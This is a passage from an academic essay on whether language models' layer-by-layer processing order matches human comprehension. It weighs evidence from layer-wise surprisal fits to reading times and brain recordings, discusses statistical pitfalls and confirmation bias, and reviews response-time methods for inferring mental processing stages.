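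The objection about missing numbers is harder to answer. For processing order, researchers can at least estimate how often the rival explanation would produce a match, by running the same analysis on systems that lack the supposed shared computation. Goldstein and colleagues did something like this with their blended layers. But nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often shared computation would produce a match, because researchers don't know of any language model that computes as people do.

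Guest and Martin point out that inference to the best explanation works only if the available explanations include a good one, and they suspect that the field may not have one yet. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish between using such reasoning to justify believing a hypothesis and using it to suggest that the hypothesis is worth testing. The second use requires less evidence, and even a likelihood ratio of 2 might be enough for a researcher choosing her next experiment.

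### Hard tasks and few solutions

In the second part of their work, Cao and Yamins defend a more optimistic view. They compare telling apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background with sorting real-world photographs into a thousand categories. Many networks could do the first task, but far fewer could do the second. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one, so the harder task cannot have more solutions. They call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions goes down as difficulty goes up, and they acknowledge that it is a tautology. They conclude that a brain and a network that both solve a very hard task will probably resemble each other in the ways that matter for solving it.

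Yamins and Nayebi based their theorems on this principle. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends the related hypothesis that, once we know a system is a neural network, relatively few further biological details affect which algorithm works best for it.

Cao and Yamins add an argument about difficult predictions, using a test from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Giere's example is the discovery of the structure of DNA. A particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph was very likely if Watson and Crick's model was right, and unlikely if the real structure was not much like the model. The test requires both conditions, which amounts to requiring a high likelihood ratio. Cao and Yamins argue that predicting neural activity in the visual system meets this test, because there are vastly more ways to get the activity wrong than right. They also point to controls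 that predicted the activity less accurately, including untrained networks and layers that corresponded to other brain areas.

Processing order is much easier to predict, because there are far fewer possible orders. Yamins and Nayebi nevertheless give weight to the finding that successive layers match successive visual areas. They argue that it rules out trivial explanations of the match, such as the large number of dimensions in a network's activity. A 2022 study by Sexton and Love, cited by Colaço and colleagues, provides some evidence against this ordered match. Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and tested how well the network then categorised images. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer.

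A simple model shows how task difficulty affects the evidence. Suppose a task has $K$ equally good solutions, and the brain and the network each reach one at random. They share a solution with probability $1/K$. As before, a shared solution produces a matching order 90% of the time.

| Number of solutions | Probability of a shared solution before the match | After a match, if different solutions match 1 time in 6 | After a match, if different solutions match 9 times in 10 |
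|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (easier task) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 (harder task) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After a match, a shared solution is far more probable for the harder task, but most of that difference was there before anyone measured the order. A match has the same likelihood ratio in both rows, 5.4 in one column and 1 in the other. If different solutions match 1 time in 6, a match is also less surprising for the harder task, where it happens 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the easier one.

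So having fewer possible solutions makes a shared mechanism more likely even before the processing orders are compared, but it does not in itself make a match in order better evidence for one. That depends on whether the remaining solutions follow different orders. They may well be less likely to differ when the task is hard, since a requirement that rules out mechanisms can also rule out orders. If only one solution remained, a match would not be further evidence of a shared mechanism, because the mechanism would already be certain to be shared.

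The match does support the claim that the task has few solutions. If different solutions match 1 time in 6, a match is about 2.6 times as likely with 2 solutions as with 20. This is close to Cao and Yamins's conclusion that a match which clearly exceeds the controls is evidence about the constraints that shaped the brain. But a researcher who uses the match to argue that the task has few solutions cannot then treat it as new evidence of a shared mechanism, because that would count the same evidence twice.

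Fewer solutions are also not necessarily more similar ones. Suppose an easy task has nine solutions, eight nearly identical and one very different. Two systems that each pick one at random will have similar solutions about 80% of the time (65 of the 81 possible pairs). If a harder version eliminates seven of the eight similar solutions, two very different ones remain, and the figure falls to 50%. The tautology guarantees only that the number of solutions does not grow. How similar the remaining solutions are depends on the task and the kind of network.

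Cao and Yamins accept several such limits. They call their approach a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. A feature of the brain may also result from an accident of evolution or the way brains develop, in which case there is no reason to expect a network that learned the same task to share it. Yamins and Nayebi also say it is "not obvious" how strongly correlations between models and brains support a conclusion about convergence. They cite a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their connection weights more different.

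## Whether the order depends on the method and on what the analyst expects

A researcher who compares a network's processing order with a person's has to choose which layers to measure, how to read them, which human data to use and which theory of human processing to test. If other reasonable choices would have given a different order, a match is weaker evidence than it looks. The reading study by Kuribayashi and colleagues is useful for checking this because it reports results for two lenses and many datasets side by side.

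### Surprisal at every layer

The study covered 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 6 to 64 layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated every word's surprisal at every layer, using the logit lens for all 21 models and the tuned lens for the 14 that had one. They describe their human data as 15 datasets, but the results cover 17 pairings of a text with a measure: four of gaze duration, three of self-paced reading, two of the Maze task and eight of the N400.

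For each pairing they fitted a regression to the human data with and without the current word's surprisal at layer $\ell$. The layer's score is the improvement in fit, measured as log-likelihood:

$$\Delta LL_\ell = LL(\text{baseline} + \mathrm{surprisal}_\ell) - LL(\text{baseline}).$$

The researchers had a reason to expect faster measures to fit earlier layers. A reader's eyes usually reach the next word after about 200 milliseconds, before the N400 peaks, so gaze duration may capture only the start of a word's processing. Maze times should cover the whole process, because readers must make a choice at each word.

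The table counts how often each fifth of the layers had the highest average score.

| Measure | Lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration | logit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | tuned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-paced reading | logit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | tuned | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maze | logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | tuned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
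| N400 | logit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | tuned | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Gaze durations mostly fit early layers, and Maze times always fit late ones. The N400 tends to fit late layers, but its best-fitting layers are scattered over most of the network.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested the pattern with a regression on all 15,833 combinations of dataset, model and layer. From the bottom of the network to the top, the fitted score falls by 12.4 thousandths of a log-likelihood unit for gaze duration, but rises by 4.6 for the N400 and 65.8 for the Maze task. Both differences from gaze duration were significant ($p < 0.001$). However, the regression treats every layer of every model as a separate observation, although neighbouring layers are very similar and the human data come from only 17 pairings. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence, especially for the N400, where the slope is small.

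### One brain response under two lenses

The N400 results for the UCL corpus, a set of sentences from novels, show how much can depend on the lens. These are the average scores, again in thousandths:

| Lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
| Tuned lens | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |

The N400 appears to match the earliest layers under the logit lens but the latest layers under the tuned lens. The two rows average over different sets of models (21 and 14), so the lens may not account for the whole difference.

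The logit lens deserves distrust in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of OPT 125M's layers, the lens's top prediction was often the word the model had just received. Surprisal from such a layer hardly measures what the model expects next. It may still help explain the N400, for example by reflecting how much a word differs from the one before it, but that would not show that the first layers make human-like predictions.

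*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues trained each tuned lens for only 250 steps, and that a 2025 revision of their paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained. Kuribayashi and colleagues used those released lenses, so a better-trained set might again change which layers are best.

The choice of words matters too. Many N400 studies record only the last word of a sentence, while reading times cover the whole sentence, so Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the final words of sentences and clauses. The UCL N400 then fitted the last fifth of the layers best under both lenses. But self-paced reading of the Natural Stories corpus, which had fitted the first fifth under the tuned lens, now fitted the last. (The figures for a third corpus, ZuCo, are identical in the two analyses, so the restriction apparently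 had no effect there.)

### Results that go the other way

In one dataset, gaze durations fitted the last layers best under both lenses. Its sentences were fillers, which experimenters mix in among the sentences they want to study. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that sentence complexity might explain why the result differs from that for the UCL corpus.

They also analysed gaze durations in 13 languages, using multilingual models and the logit lens. In 11 of the 13, the best scores came from the last two fifths of the layers. They suggest that multilingual models process other languages in a partly English form in the middle layers, which would make those layers fit readers of other languages badly. This doesn't explain the English result, because the fourth fifth of the layers also fitted English gaze durations best, with a score of 23.53 against 4.51 for the first fifth.

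Other brain responses to the UCL sentences most directly challenge a link between speed and depth. The P600, measured 500 to 700 milliseconds after a word, comes later than the N400, so it should fit even later layers. But it fitted the first fifth of the layers best under both lenses, as did two other late responses. Kuribayashi and colleagues say they could not confirm the relationship for this wider set of measures, and it seems to hold mainly for the four well-established ones.

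### What survives a change of method

The fairest comparisons use the same text for different measures. In Natural Stories, self-paced reading fits early layers and the Maze task fits late ones under both lenses. In ZuCo, the N400 fits later layers than gaze duration under both lenses, although the N400 scores are tiny. In the UCL corpus, gaze and the N400 follow the expected order only with the tuned lens. For the filler sentences, gaze and Maze times both fit the last fifth of the layers best, but the fit depends far more on depth for the Maze task.

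The contrast between ordinary reading and the Maze task is therefore fairly solid, but it may reflect how much context people use rather than timing. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles that of a simple model that considers only the previous word, while surprisal from later layers resembles that of a large model with access to the whole context. They argue that people use more context in the Maze task than in ordinary reading. Deeper layers could then fit Maze times because both depend on more context, whether or not the model's steps happen in the same order as people's.

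Support for a finer distinction between fast and slow eye movements is mixed. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, applied the logit lens to 12 newer models and compared them with people reading English as a second language. For each gaze measure, they averaged the layers, weighted by score, and expressed the result as a fraction of the network's depth. Total gaze time, which includes later returns to a word, had a deeper average than first-pass gaze in all 12 models for readers with large vocabularies and in 10 for readers with small vocabularies. But the average shift was only 0.05 for the first group and 0.03 for the second. The models differed more from one another, with first-pass averages ranging from 0.485 to 0.620 for the first group. In the UCL corpus, the logit lens gave the opposite order, with total reading time fitting slightly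 earlier layers than first-pass gaze did.

The claim that inner layers fit reading times better than the last layer is more robust, although the way Kuribayashi and colleagues tested it favours inner layers. They picked the layer that fit each dataset best and measured its fit on the same data. A large model has more layers to choose from, so its best score will be higher by chance. If layer scores were independent random numbers, the best of 6 would on average lie 1.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 64 about 2.3. The real gap should be smaller because layers resemble each other.

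Two results suggest that this selection does not explain the finding. In larger models, typically around 80% of the inner layers beat the best score on reading data from any last layer in the same model family. Hayakawa and Saggion also selected a layer using 11 texts and tested it on a twelfth. The selected layer generally beat the last one for first-pass gaze, though the improvement was small.

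Riccio and Maturo took a different approach and asked whether people read a word more slowly if a model settles its prediction of that word at a later layer. If $s_\ell$ is the word's surprisal at layer $\ell$ of a network with $L$ layers, its "resolution depth" is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v_\ell \, |s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}|}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}|}, \qquad v_\ell = \frac{\ell - \tfrac12}{L}.$$

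In a four-layer network where surprisal falls by 6 bits at the first layer and by 2 bits at the last, $D$ is about 0.31. If surprisal instead fell by 2 bits at the first layer and by 6 bits at the last, $D$ would be about 0.69.

Across eight English reading datasets and ten models, $D$ improved predictions of reading times on held-out text, even after Riccio and Maturo allowed for the word's final surprisal and the best single layer. People read late-resolving words, and the words after them, more slowly. The improvement disappeared when the layers were shuffled. It was also small, about 2% of what final surprisal contributed, and uneven. GPT-2's gain depended on one dataset and Pythia's on another. Almost nothing remained ($p = 0.39$) when Riccio and Maturo used the logit lens throughout and left out the input representation, so even in this careful study the result depends on the lens.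 They call their analyses exploratory.

### Nine layers that drift in one direction

A different problem in the brain-recording studies is judging how surprising an orderly sequence of layers should be. Raugel and colleagues measured nine layers in each model. Nine layers can come in $9! = 362{,}880$ orders, so a perfect match would have a probability of 1 in 362,880 if every order were equally likely. A test that shuffles the layers assumes that they are. The standard significance test for a correlation similarly assumes that the nine peak times vary independently.

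Each layer adds an update to the representation it receives, so neighbouring layers are not independent. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of internal activity in Pythia 12B change smoothly with depth once two outlying dimensions are removed. A tuned lens trained for one layer also usually works on nearby layers with a small loss of accuracy. If two layers carry nearly the same information, they should match the brain at nearly the same moment, so the best-match times will tend to change gradually from layer to layer.

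Suppose each layer peaks either 20 milliseconds after the one below it or 20 milliseconds before it. The direction is the same throughout the network and is set by chance rather than by shared computation. The correlation between layer and peak time will then be +1 half the time and −1 the other half. With a little noise, it will still be near-perfect and positive about half the time, and in those cases a shuffle test will give odds of several hundred thousand to one against getting such a high correlation by randomly ordering the layers.

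The problem remains if the drift can change direction. Suppose the peak times rise steadily up to one of the nine layers and then fall at the same rate, and each layer is equally likely to be the turning point. The correlation is 1 if the turn comes at layer 9, 0.97 at layer 8, 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.58 at layer 6. Three of the nine turning points therefore give a correlation above the significance threshold of about 0.67. Under the usual test's assumptions, this would happen by chance 2.5% of the time.

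In the earlier example, shared computation has a prior probability of 0.2 and produces a match 90% of the time. If arbitrary drift produces a match half the time, a match raises the probability of shared computation only to 0.31.

Untrained vision networks show a reversed order, so drift in the "wrong" direction does occur. But smoothness does not guarantee a strong correlation in either direction. The bidirectional models had no significant order, although their layers also build on one another. The 50% figure is therefore best read as a warning about the significance test, not as an estimate for real models. GPT-2 XL outperformed the blended layers that Goldstein and colleagues used, which are a better comparison than shuffled layers because they also change smoothly.

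The natural reply is that the result was replicated, since all nine main models in the study by Raugel and colleagues had a positive correlation. If each model's correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all nine being positive would be 1 in 512.

Raugel and colleagues compared all nine models with the same three people listening to the same audiobooks. If the models also resemble one another closely enough, the nine results provide no more independent evidence than one. Averaging the models adds no listeners, and the error bars on the averaged peak times show variation between models, not between people.

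Agreement with the ECoG study is stronger evidence than the same result in a tenth model would be, because Goldstein and colleagues used different listeners, a different story and a different kind of recording. Together, the two studies make it less likely that the direction of the order is due to chance. They do not rule out explanations that predict this direction, such as early layers carrying more information about the previous word.

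### Where expectations can enter

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson defined it roughly this way in a 1998 review and emphasised that people often do it without intending to.

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is the classic demonstration. He told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected a rule such as "even numbers going up by two", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and were told that these fitted. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Students who tried 1, 2, 3 would have learned that their suspected rule was wrong, because that set breaks it but still fits the real one.

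In research on processing order, analysts' expectations can affect the findings through the choice of layers, lens and dataset. Kuribayashi and colleagues used two lenses and eight N400 datasets, which gave 16 results. The best match came from the last fifth of the layers in 7 of them and from the first fifth in 3. A researcher who had run only one of these analyses could have reported a late match or an early one, and would have been more likely to question the result if she had not expected it.

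The human theory is flexible too. The P600 is slower than the N400, so a theory that links slow responses to late layers should cover it. Restricting the theory to "well-established" measures after seeing the P600 results protects it from the strongest evidence against it. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) raises a similar problem for surprisal theory. Garden-path sentences lead readers into a wrong interpretation that they must then correct, and standard language models greatly underestimate how much this slows readers. The study fine-tuned models on such sentences until their surprisal fitted the slowdowns, including those on sentences held out from training. If researchers can find a model to fit each awkward result, it is unclear what evidence could falsify the theory.

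Expectations can also affect how researchers describe their results. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that their findings held for unpredicted words, despite the exception in one brain area. Shou and Guan judged eight models favourably, although five of them did not show the predicted order. Kuribayashi and colleagues offered special explanations for late-layer gaze results but not for early-layer ones, and in their abstract they mention the link between fast measures and early layers but not the exceptions.

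These examples show uneven treatment of matches and mismatches, but not that anyone chose an analysis because it gave the expected answer. Kuribayashi and colleagues published the unfavourable scores and said in the main text that the wider set of measures did not support the pattern, so readers can check the pattern themselves.

An explanation for a mismatch may also be correct. If complex sentences fit later layers, other difficult sentences should too, which can be tested. According to Hayakawa and Saggion, a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi's group found that deeper layers better capture difficulty in syntactically challenging constructions, while shallower layers do better for natural reading. This finding supports the explanation with evidence beyond the result it was meant to explain.

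### Human-like wording in research papers

Some evidence suggests that researchers habitually describe models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model. They hid the name of the technology in each sentence and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit in its place:

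$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}.$$

An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence had a positive score, meaning that a human pronoun fits better. The share of such abstracts rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models. In a separate collection of language-processing papers from 2007 to 2022, research on interpreting models was among the topics with the highest rates.

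Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the wording reflects deeper assumptions, and they discuss five: that human-like methods are best for training models, that models need to reason about human values to be safe, that tests designed for people suit models, that human-like behaviour deserves human-like judgements about intention, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person. They accept that such assumptions have often been useful, but want researchers to also consider alternatives.

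None of the five is about processing order, but researchers in a field that routinely starts from human comparisons will probably test for a human order more often than for any other. That affects which matches they find, because they cannot discover that a competing order fits better if they never test it.

Anthropomorphic wording in abstracts is weaker evidence about how researchers analyse data. One sentence is enough to put an abstract in the anthropomorphic group, and Ibrahim and Cheng found that some of the verbs that produce high scores are common in papers about language models. A researcher can write that a model "understands" a sentence and still test fairly how it processes sentences.

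To test whether expectations bias the analysis, one could give the same data to two groups of analysts, one that knows the predicted order and one that sees the layers under scrambled labels. If only the informed group tended to find the predicted order, expectation would be the likely cause. None of the studies of processing order discussed here made this comparison, so they show only that such bias was possible.

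Trying several analyses and reporting any match can weaken the evidence, even if the researcher carries out each analysis correctly and has no preference for the result. Suppose one analysis produces a match 1 time in 6 if the rival explanation is true, and 9 times in 10 if the model shares a computation with people. A researcher who tries three independent analyses will find at least one match 42% of the time if the rival explanation is true, since $1 - (5/6)^3 \approx 0.42$, and almost always if the computation is shared. If she reports any match, the likelihood ratio falls from 5.4 to 2.4. With a prior of 0.2, the reported match raises the probability of shared computation to 0.37 instead of 0.57.

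## Whether there is one human order to match

A researcher who fixed every choice of lens, layer and dataset in advance would still need a human order to compare with the network's. Psychologists have tried to establish such orders since the 1860s, at first using only response times. Their methods can show that a task involves separate processes, but are much less able to establish the order in which those processes happen.

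### Stages from response times

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders devised the first method, which compares three tasks described in *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988). Task A has one stimulus and one response. Task B has several stimuli, each with its own response. Task C also has several stimuli, but the participant responds to only one of them. Donders reasoned that task C requires people to tell the stimuli apart, and that task B also requires them to choose a response. If the average times were 200 milliseconds for A, 240 for C and 290 for B, telling the stimuli apart would take 40 milliseconds and choosing a response would take 50.

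The subtraction works only if the processes run strictly one after another and if adding one leaves the others unchanged. The second assumption is doubtful. For example, someone doing task C has to be ready to hold back, which could slow her movement as well as adding a step.

In Saul Sternberg's additive-factor method of 1969, the experimenter makes two processes harder, separately and together, and checks whether the combined delay equals the sum of the separate delays. This avoids the problem because she does not add or remove a process. Suppose process A takes 200 milliseconds when it is easy and 250 when it is hard, and process B takes 150 when it is easy and 230 when it is hard. The table gives the response times if the person must complete both before responding.

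| Condition | A and B one after the other | A and B at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 350 | 200 |
| Only A hard | 400 | 250 |
| Only B hard | 430 | 230 |
| Both hard | 480 | 250 |

When A and B run one after the other, making A harder always adds 50 milliseconds to the response time. When they run at the same time, it adds 50 milliseconds if B is easy but only 20 if B is hard, because the person is already waiting for B to finish.

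Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, applies this reasoning to an experiment by Sanders and colleagues. They asked 16 people to name digits after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Some digits were degraded to make them hard to see, and in some blocks people had to answer with the name of a different digit. Lack of sleep added 17 milliseconds to response times for clear digits and 98 for degraded ones, but this delay did not depend on the naming rule. Degrading the digits also added the same delay under either rule. Sternberg concludes that the task has at least two stages, and that lack of sleep slows the identification of the digit but not the choice of a response.

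The additive pattern does not show which stage came first, since 200 + 150 and 150 + 200 give the same total. Identification presumably came first, because a person has to identify a digit before choosing the right name for it. That argument comes from the logic of the task, so it would apply equally to a machine. Sternberg also notes that response times alone could not distinguish two successive stages from two processes that alternate several times.

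He also warns against confusing a stage with a place in the brain. A reader might use the same brain circuit to form a first interpretation of a blurred word and then to revise it, which would be two stages in one circuit. In a transformer, each layer is both a step and a separate piece of machinery, so even a well-established sequence of human stages need not correspond to a sequence of layers.

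### Processes that overlap

In Sternberg's stage model, one process finishes before the next begins. McClelland's 1979 cascade model instead has every process continuously passing partial results to the next, so a reader could start working out what a word means while still identifying its letters. McClelland showed that slowing two different processes should have additive effects in this model as well, so additive delays cannot rule out overlap.

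*Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages* (Stafford and Gurney, 2011) raises a similar objection using computer models of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may itself name a different colour. Sternberg's reply, *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), accepts that additive delays support a stage model without implying it, but points out that the single-process simulation did not produce additive delays. Every model known to produce them contains distinct processes, each affected by its own factor. Additivity is therefore better evidence that two processes are distinct than that one follows the other.

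Processes that run entirely in parallel can also look serial. In a 1966 experiment, Sternberg asked people to hold a short list in memory and decide whether a new item was on it. Response times rose linearly with the length of the list, and he inferred that people check the items one by one. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that this result ruled out parallel models in which each comparison runs at full speed no matter how many there are, but not parallel models in which the comparisons share a limited capacity.

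A simple case shows why. Suppose that a single comparison takes 100 milliseconds on average and that its chance of finishing in the next millisecond is always the same. These are the average times to complete all the comparisons:

| Items | One by one | In parallel, each at full speed | In parallel, sharing a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 183 | 300 |
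| 4 | 400 | 208 | 400 |

In the last column, four comparisons each run at a quarter of full speed, so the first to finish takes 100 milliseconds on average. Each time one finishes, the remaining comparisons divide the capacity between them. The first and last columns have the same full distribution of times as well as the same averages, so no amount of response-time data from this task could distinguish the two models.

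Townsend points out that response times that stay flat as the list grows are good evidence of parallel processing, whereas rising times show only that capacity is limited. He complains that researchers kept treating rising times as proof of serial processing for years after theorists had shown the inference to be faulty. Researchers worked on better tests for more than two decades after his first results, but Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still describe serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart".

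One better test is the shrinking delay in the first table, since Townsend shows that independent parallel processes produce it whenever all of them must finish before the response. Roberts and Sternberg used the full distribution of response times in five datasets to test a stage model and two rivals, and only the stage model passed. Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, estimate the number and length of stages from EEG. But such tests depend on simple tasks in which an experimenter can slow one process at a time, and it is far harder to slow only the processing of a sentence's grammar or only the processing of its meaning.

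### Grammar first, or everything at once

The main dispute about sentence comprehension is whether people work out a sentence's grammar before its meaning. Angela Friederici's influential 2002 model divides comprehension into three phases. Between roughly 100 and 300 milliseconds after a word begins, the listener uses its word class to build a phrase structure. Between about 300 and 500 milliseconds, the listener works out meaning and who did what to whom. After that, the listener combines the results and repairs any conflicts. On interactive accounts, by contrast, people use grammar, meaning and context as soon as each becomes available, so none of them always comes first.

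Friederici's case for the grammar-first view relies on an early brain response, a negative deflection within about 200 milliseconds of a word of the wrong class. The two best-known brain responses to language come later, and their order seems to contradict her view. *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) puts the N400, which is sensitive to meaning, at about 250 to 500 milliseconds, and the P600, which follows complex or faulty grammar, at about 600. Friederici and her colleagues played people German sentences that amount to "The door lock was in the eaten", which are both ungrammatical and absurd. They found the early response and a P600 but no N400, as if the listeners had stopped looking for a meaning once the grammar failed.

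Critics reply that the faulty and correct sentences in such experiments often differ in the word before the critical one, so the early response may be left over from that word. Van den Brink and Hagoort (2004) used Dutch words whose class became clear only from their endings. The N400 began before listeners could have known the class, which is hard to explain if the brain must process grammar before meaning. The P600 is also not purely a response to grammar. Kim and Osterhout (2005) found a P600 for sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring the kids", which is grammatical but gives the meal and the kids absurd roles.

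These results show that people have usually registered a problem of meaning by about 400 milliseconds, and that grammatical problems produce a large response later. They do not show when either kind of processing begins, because both responses are reactions to something unexpected or difficult. A person may have been using grammar smoothly long before an error produced a visible response.

### Sounds, words and meaning in the same moment

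Gwilliams and colleagues tried to track the information itself instead of reactions to errors. They recorded MEG from 21 people who listened to two hours of stories, and trained linear models to read 54 properties of each word from the recordings. They grouped the properties into six levels and timed them from the end of the word:

| Level | Readable from (ms) | Readable until (ms) |
|---|---|---|
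| Speech sounds | −40 | 230 |
| Word form | −130 | 550 |
| Word class and similar properties | −170 | 200 |
| Grammatical operations, such as closing a phrase | −190 | 1,200 |
| Grammatical state, such as depth in the sentence | whole period examined | whole period examined |
| Meaning, from word vectors | whole period examined | whole period examined |

For 270 milliseconds around the end of a word, all six levels were readable at the same time. The activity pattern carrying each level also kept changing, fastest for speech sounds. Gwilliams and colleagues suggest that this lets the brain hold on to one word while taking in the next, without mixing them up.

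The levels did have an order, but it ran from the top down, with higher levels becoming readable earlier ($r = -0.82$). Gwilliams and colleagues think that context lets listeners anticipate grammar and meaning before they have heard all the sounds. They predict that the order is bottom-up at the beginning of a story, when there is little context, and reverses as the story goes on.

Part of the reversal may arise simply because the speech sounds in this analysis are apparently those at the end of the word, which listeners hear only when the word is nearly over. The average word lasted 293 milliseconds, so grammatical operations became readable about 100 milliseconds after a typical word began, which need not involve prediction. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers timed everything from the start of the word. They also removed the effects of loudness and pitch from the recordings,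 and simulated brain responses to check whether the properties' own regularities could produce the result. The simulations raised doubts about the result for grammatical state, which changes so slowly from word to word that a brief response to it looks long, but they did not reproduce the timing of the other levels.

The order also depends on which part of each window one compares. The four lower levels become readable in order from grammar down to speech sounds, but ordering them by the midpoint of their windows puts word class first, followed by speech sounds, word form and grammatical operations. The midpoint for grammatical operations is 505 milliseconds after the end of the word, compared with 95 for speech sounds. The layer-time studies use a third measure, the time of best match. This difference may explain why deeper layers can match later brain activity even though Gwilliams and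 colleagues found that more abstract information appears earlier.

Earlier EEG studies had found the bottom-up order. Gwilliams and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier studies having looked at how surprising a sound or word was, whereas theirs looked at which sound or word class it was. Surprise about sounds comes before surprise about grammar and meaning, even in continuous speech. Two researchers could therefore study the same listeners and correctly report opposite orders.

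Results for isolated words differ again. Clarke, Tyler and Marslen-Wilson (2024), in *Hearing what is being said*, used MEG and found that information about sounds became detectable within 40 to 50 milliseconds, about word form within 60 to 70, and about meaning from 100 to 110. This is the textbook order, and it fits the idea that listeners without context have to start from the sounds. But the steps are only tens of milliseconds apart, and most locations in a central group of brain areas carried all three kinds of information. Clarke and colleagues think this conflicts with the conventional view of separate levels.

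### Linguistic levels against the same recordings

Goldstein and colleagues tested the textbook sequence directly on the electrode recordings that had matched the layers of GPT-2 XL. They described each word in the podcast at four levels:

- **Sounds:** 33 yes-or-no features for each speech sound, such as whether it is voiced, with room for the 17 sounds of the longest word.
- **Word parts:** which of the podcast's 1,042 morphemes the word contains. Morphemes are the smallest units of meaning, such as "un-" or "-ed".
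- **Grammar:** the word class of the word itself, of the word it depends on, and of its leftmost and rightmost dependents.
- **Meaning:** a list of 96 numbers from a program trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations.

Goldstein and colleagues ran the same regressions on these descriptions as on the model's layers. All four levels predicted some brain activity, though less well than the language model did. Their peak times showed no significant order ($p > 0.1$). The researchers take this as a sign that language models describe the timing of comprehension better than the classical levels do, but acknowledge that features built in other ways might do better, perhaps even better than the language models.

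The comparison is uneven because with four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, while with 48 points 0.29 is enough. By rank alone, four levels can be ordered in 24 ways, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 24, or about 0.04. The probability of a match as good as one with a single pair of neighbours swapped is at least 4 in 24, or 0.17. The four-point test could therefore detect the classical sequence only if the match was almost perfect, so it gives little reason to think that people lack such a sequence.

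The features also have weaknesses. A name recogniser captures only a small part of meaning, and the BERT studies placed name recognition at different points in the sequence. The grammatical features can include information about words the listener has not yet heard. In "the monkey ate", for instance, "monkey" depends on the verb that follows it. Goldstein and colleagues kept future words out of the language model's representations, but the grammatical features can reintroduce them, which could make grammar appear to peak later than it does.

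Gwilliams and colleagues used a richer set of features and more listeners, and they did find a relation between level and timing, though the order was the reverse of the classical one. Goldstein and colleagues were therefore right to allow for better features.

### Two meanings of "human-like"

Research on processing order in language models uses two human standards. Probing studies compare models with the classical sequence, while layer-time studies compare them with the timing of brain activity. BERT roughly follows the classical sequence on average but, like other bidirectional models, matches the brain's timing poorly. GPT-2 XL matched the brain's timing in recordings where the classical levels showed no order.

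BERT does not match the brain's timing, so these three assumptions cannot all be true: people process grammar before meaning, BERT does too, and layer-time correlations reliably detect such a shared order. There are reasons to doubt each one. Gwilliams and colleagues found that grammar and meaning can be read from brain activity together for long periods. Niu and colleagues found that the two differ little in depth in BERT. BERT also has access to later words, which could disturb the match in timing even if its steps were in a human order.

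The two results can also both be correct because correlations do not carry over from one pair of things to the next. If a model's depth correlates with the classical sequence at $r_1$, and the classical sequence correlates with brain timing at $r_2$, the correlation $r_3$ between depth and brain timing can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \;\le\; r_3 \;\le\; r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

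If the model's depth correlates with the linguists' sequence at $r_1 = 0.8$, and that sequence correlates with the brain's timing at $r_2 = 0.6$, the correlation between the model's depth and the brain's timing can be anything from 0 to 0.96. So a model could fit the sequence well, and the sequence could fit the brain fairly well, even if the model's depth had no relation to the brain's timing.

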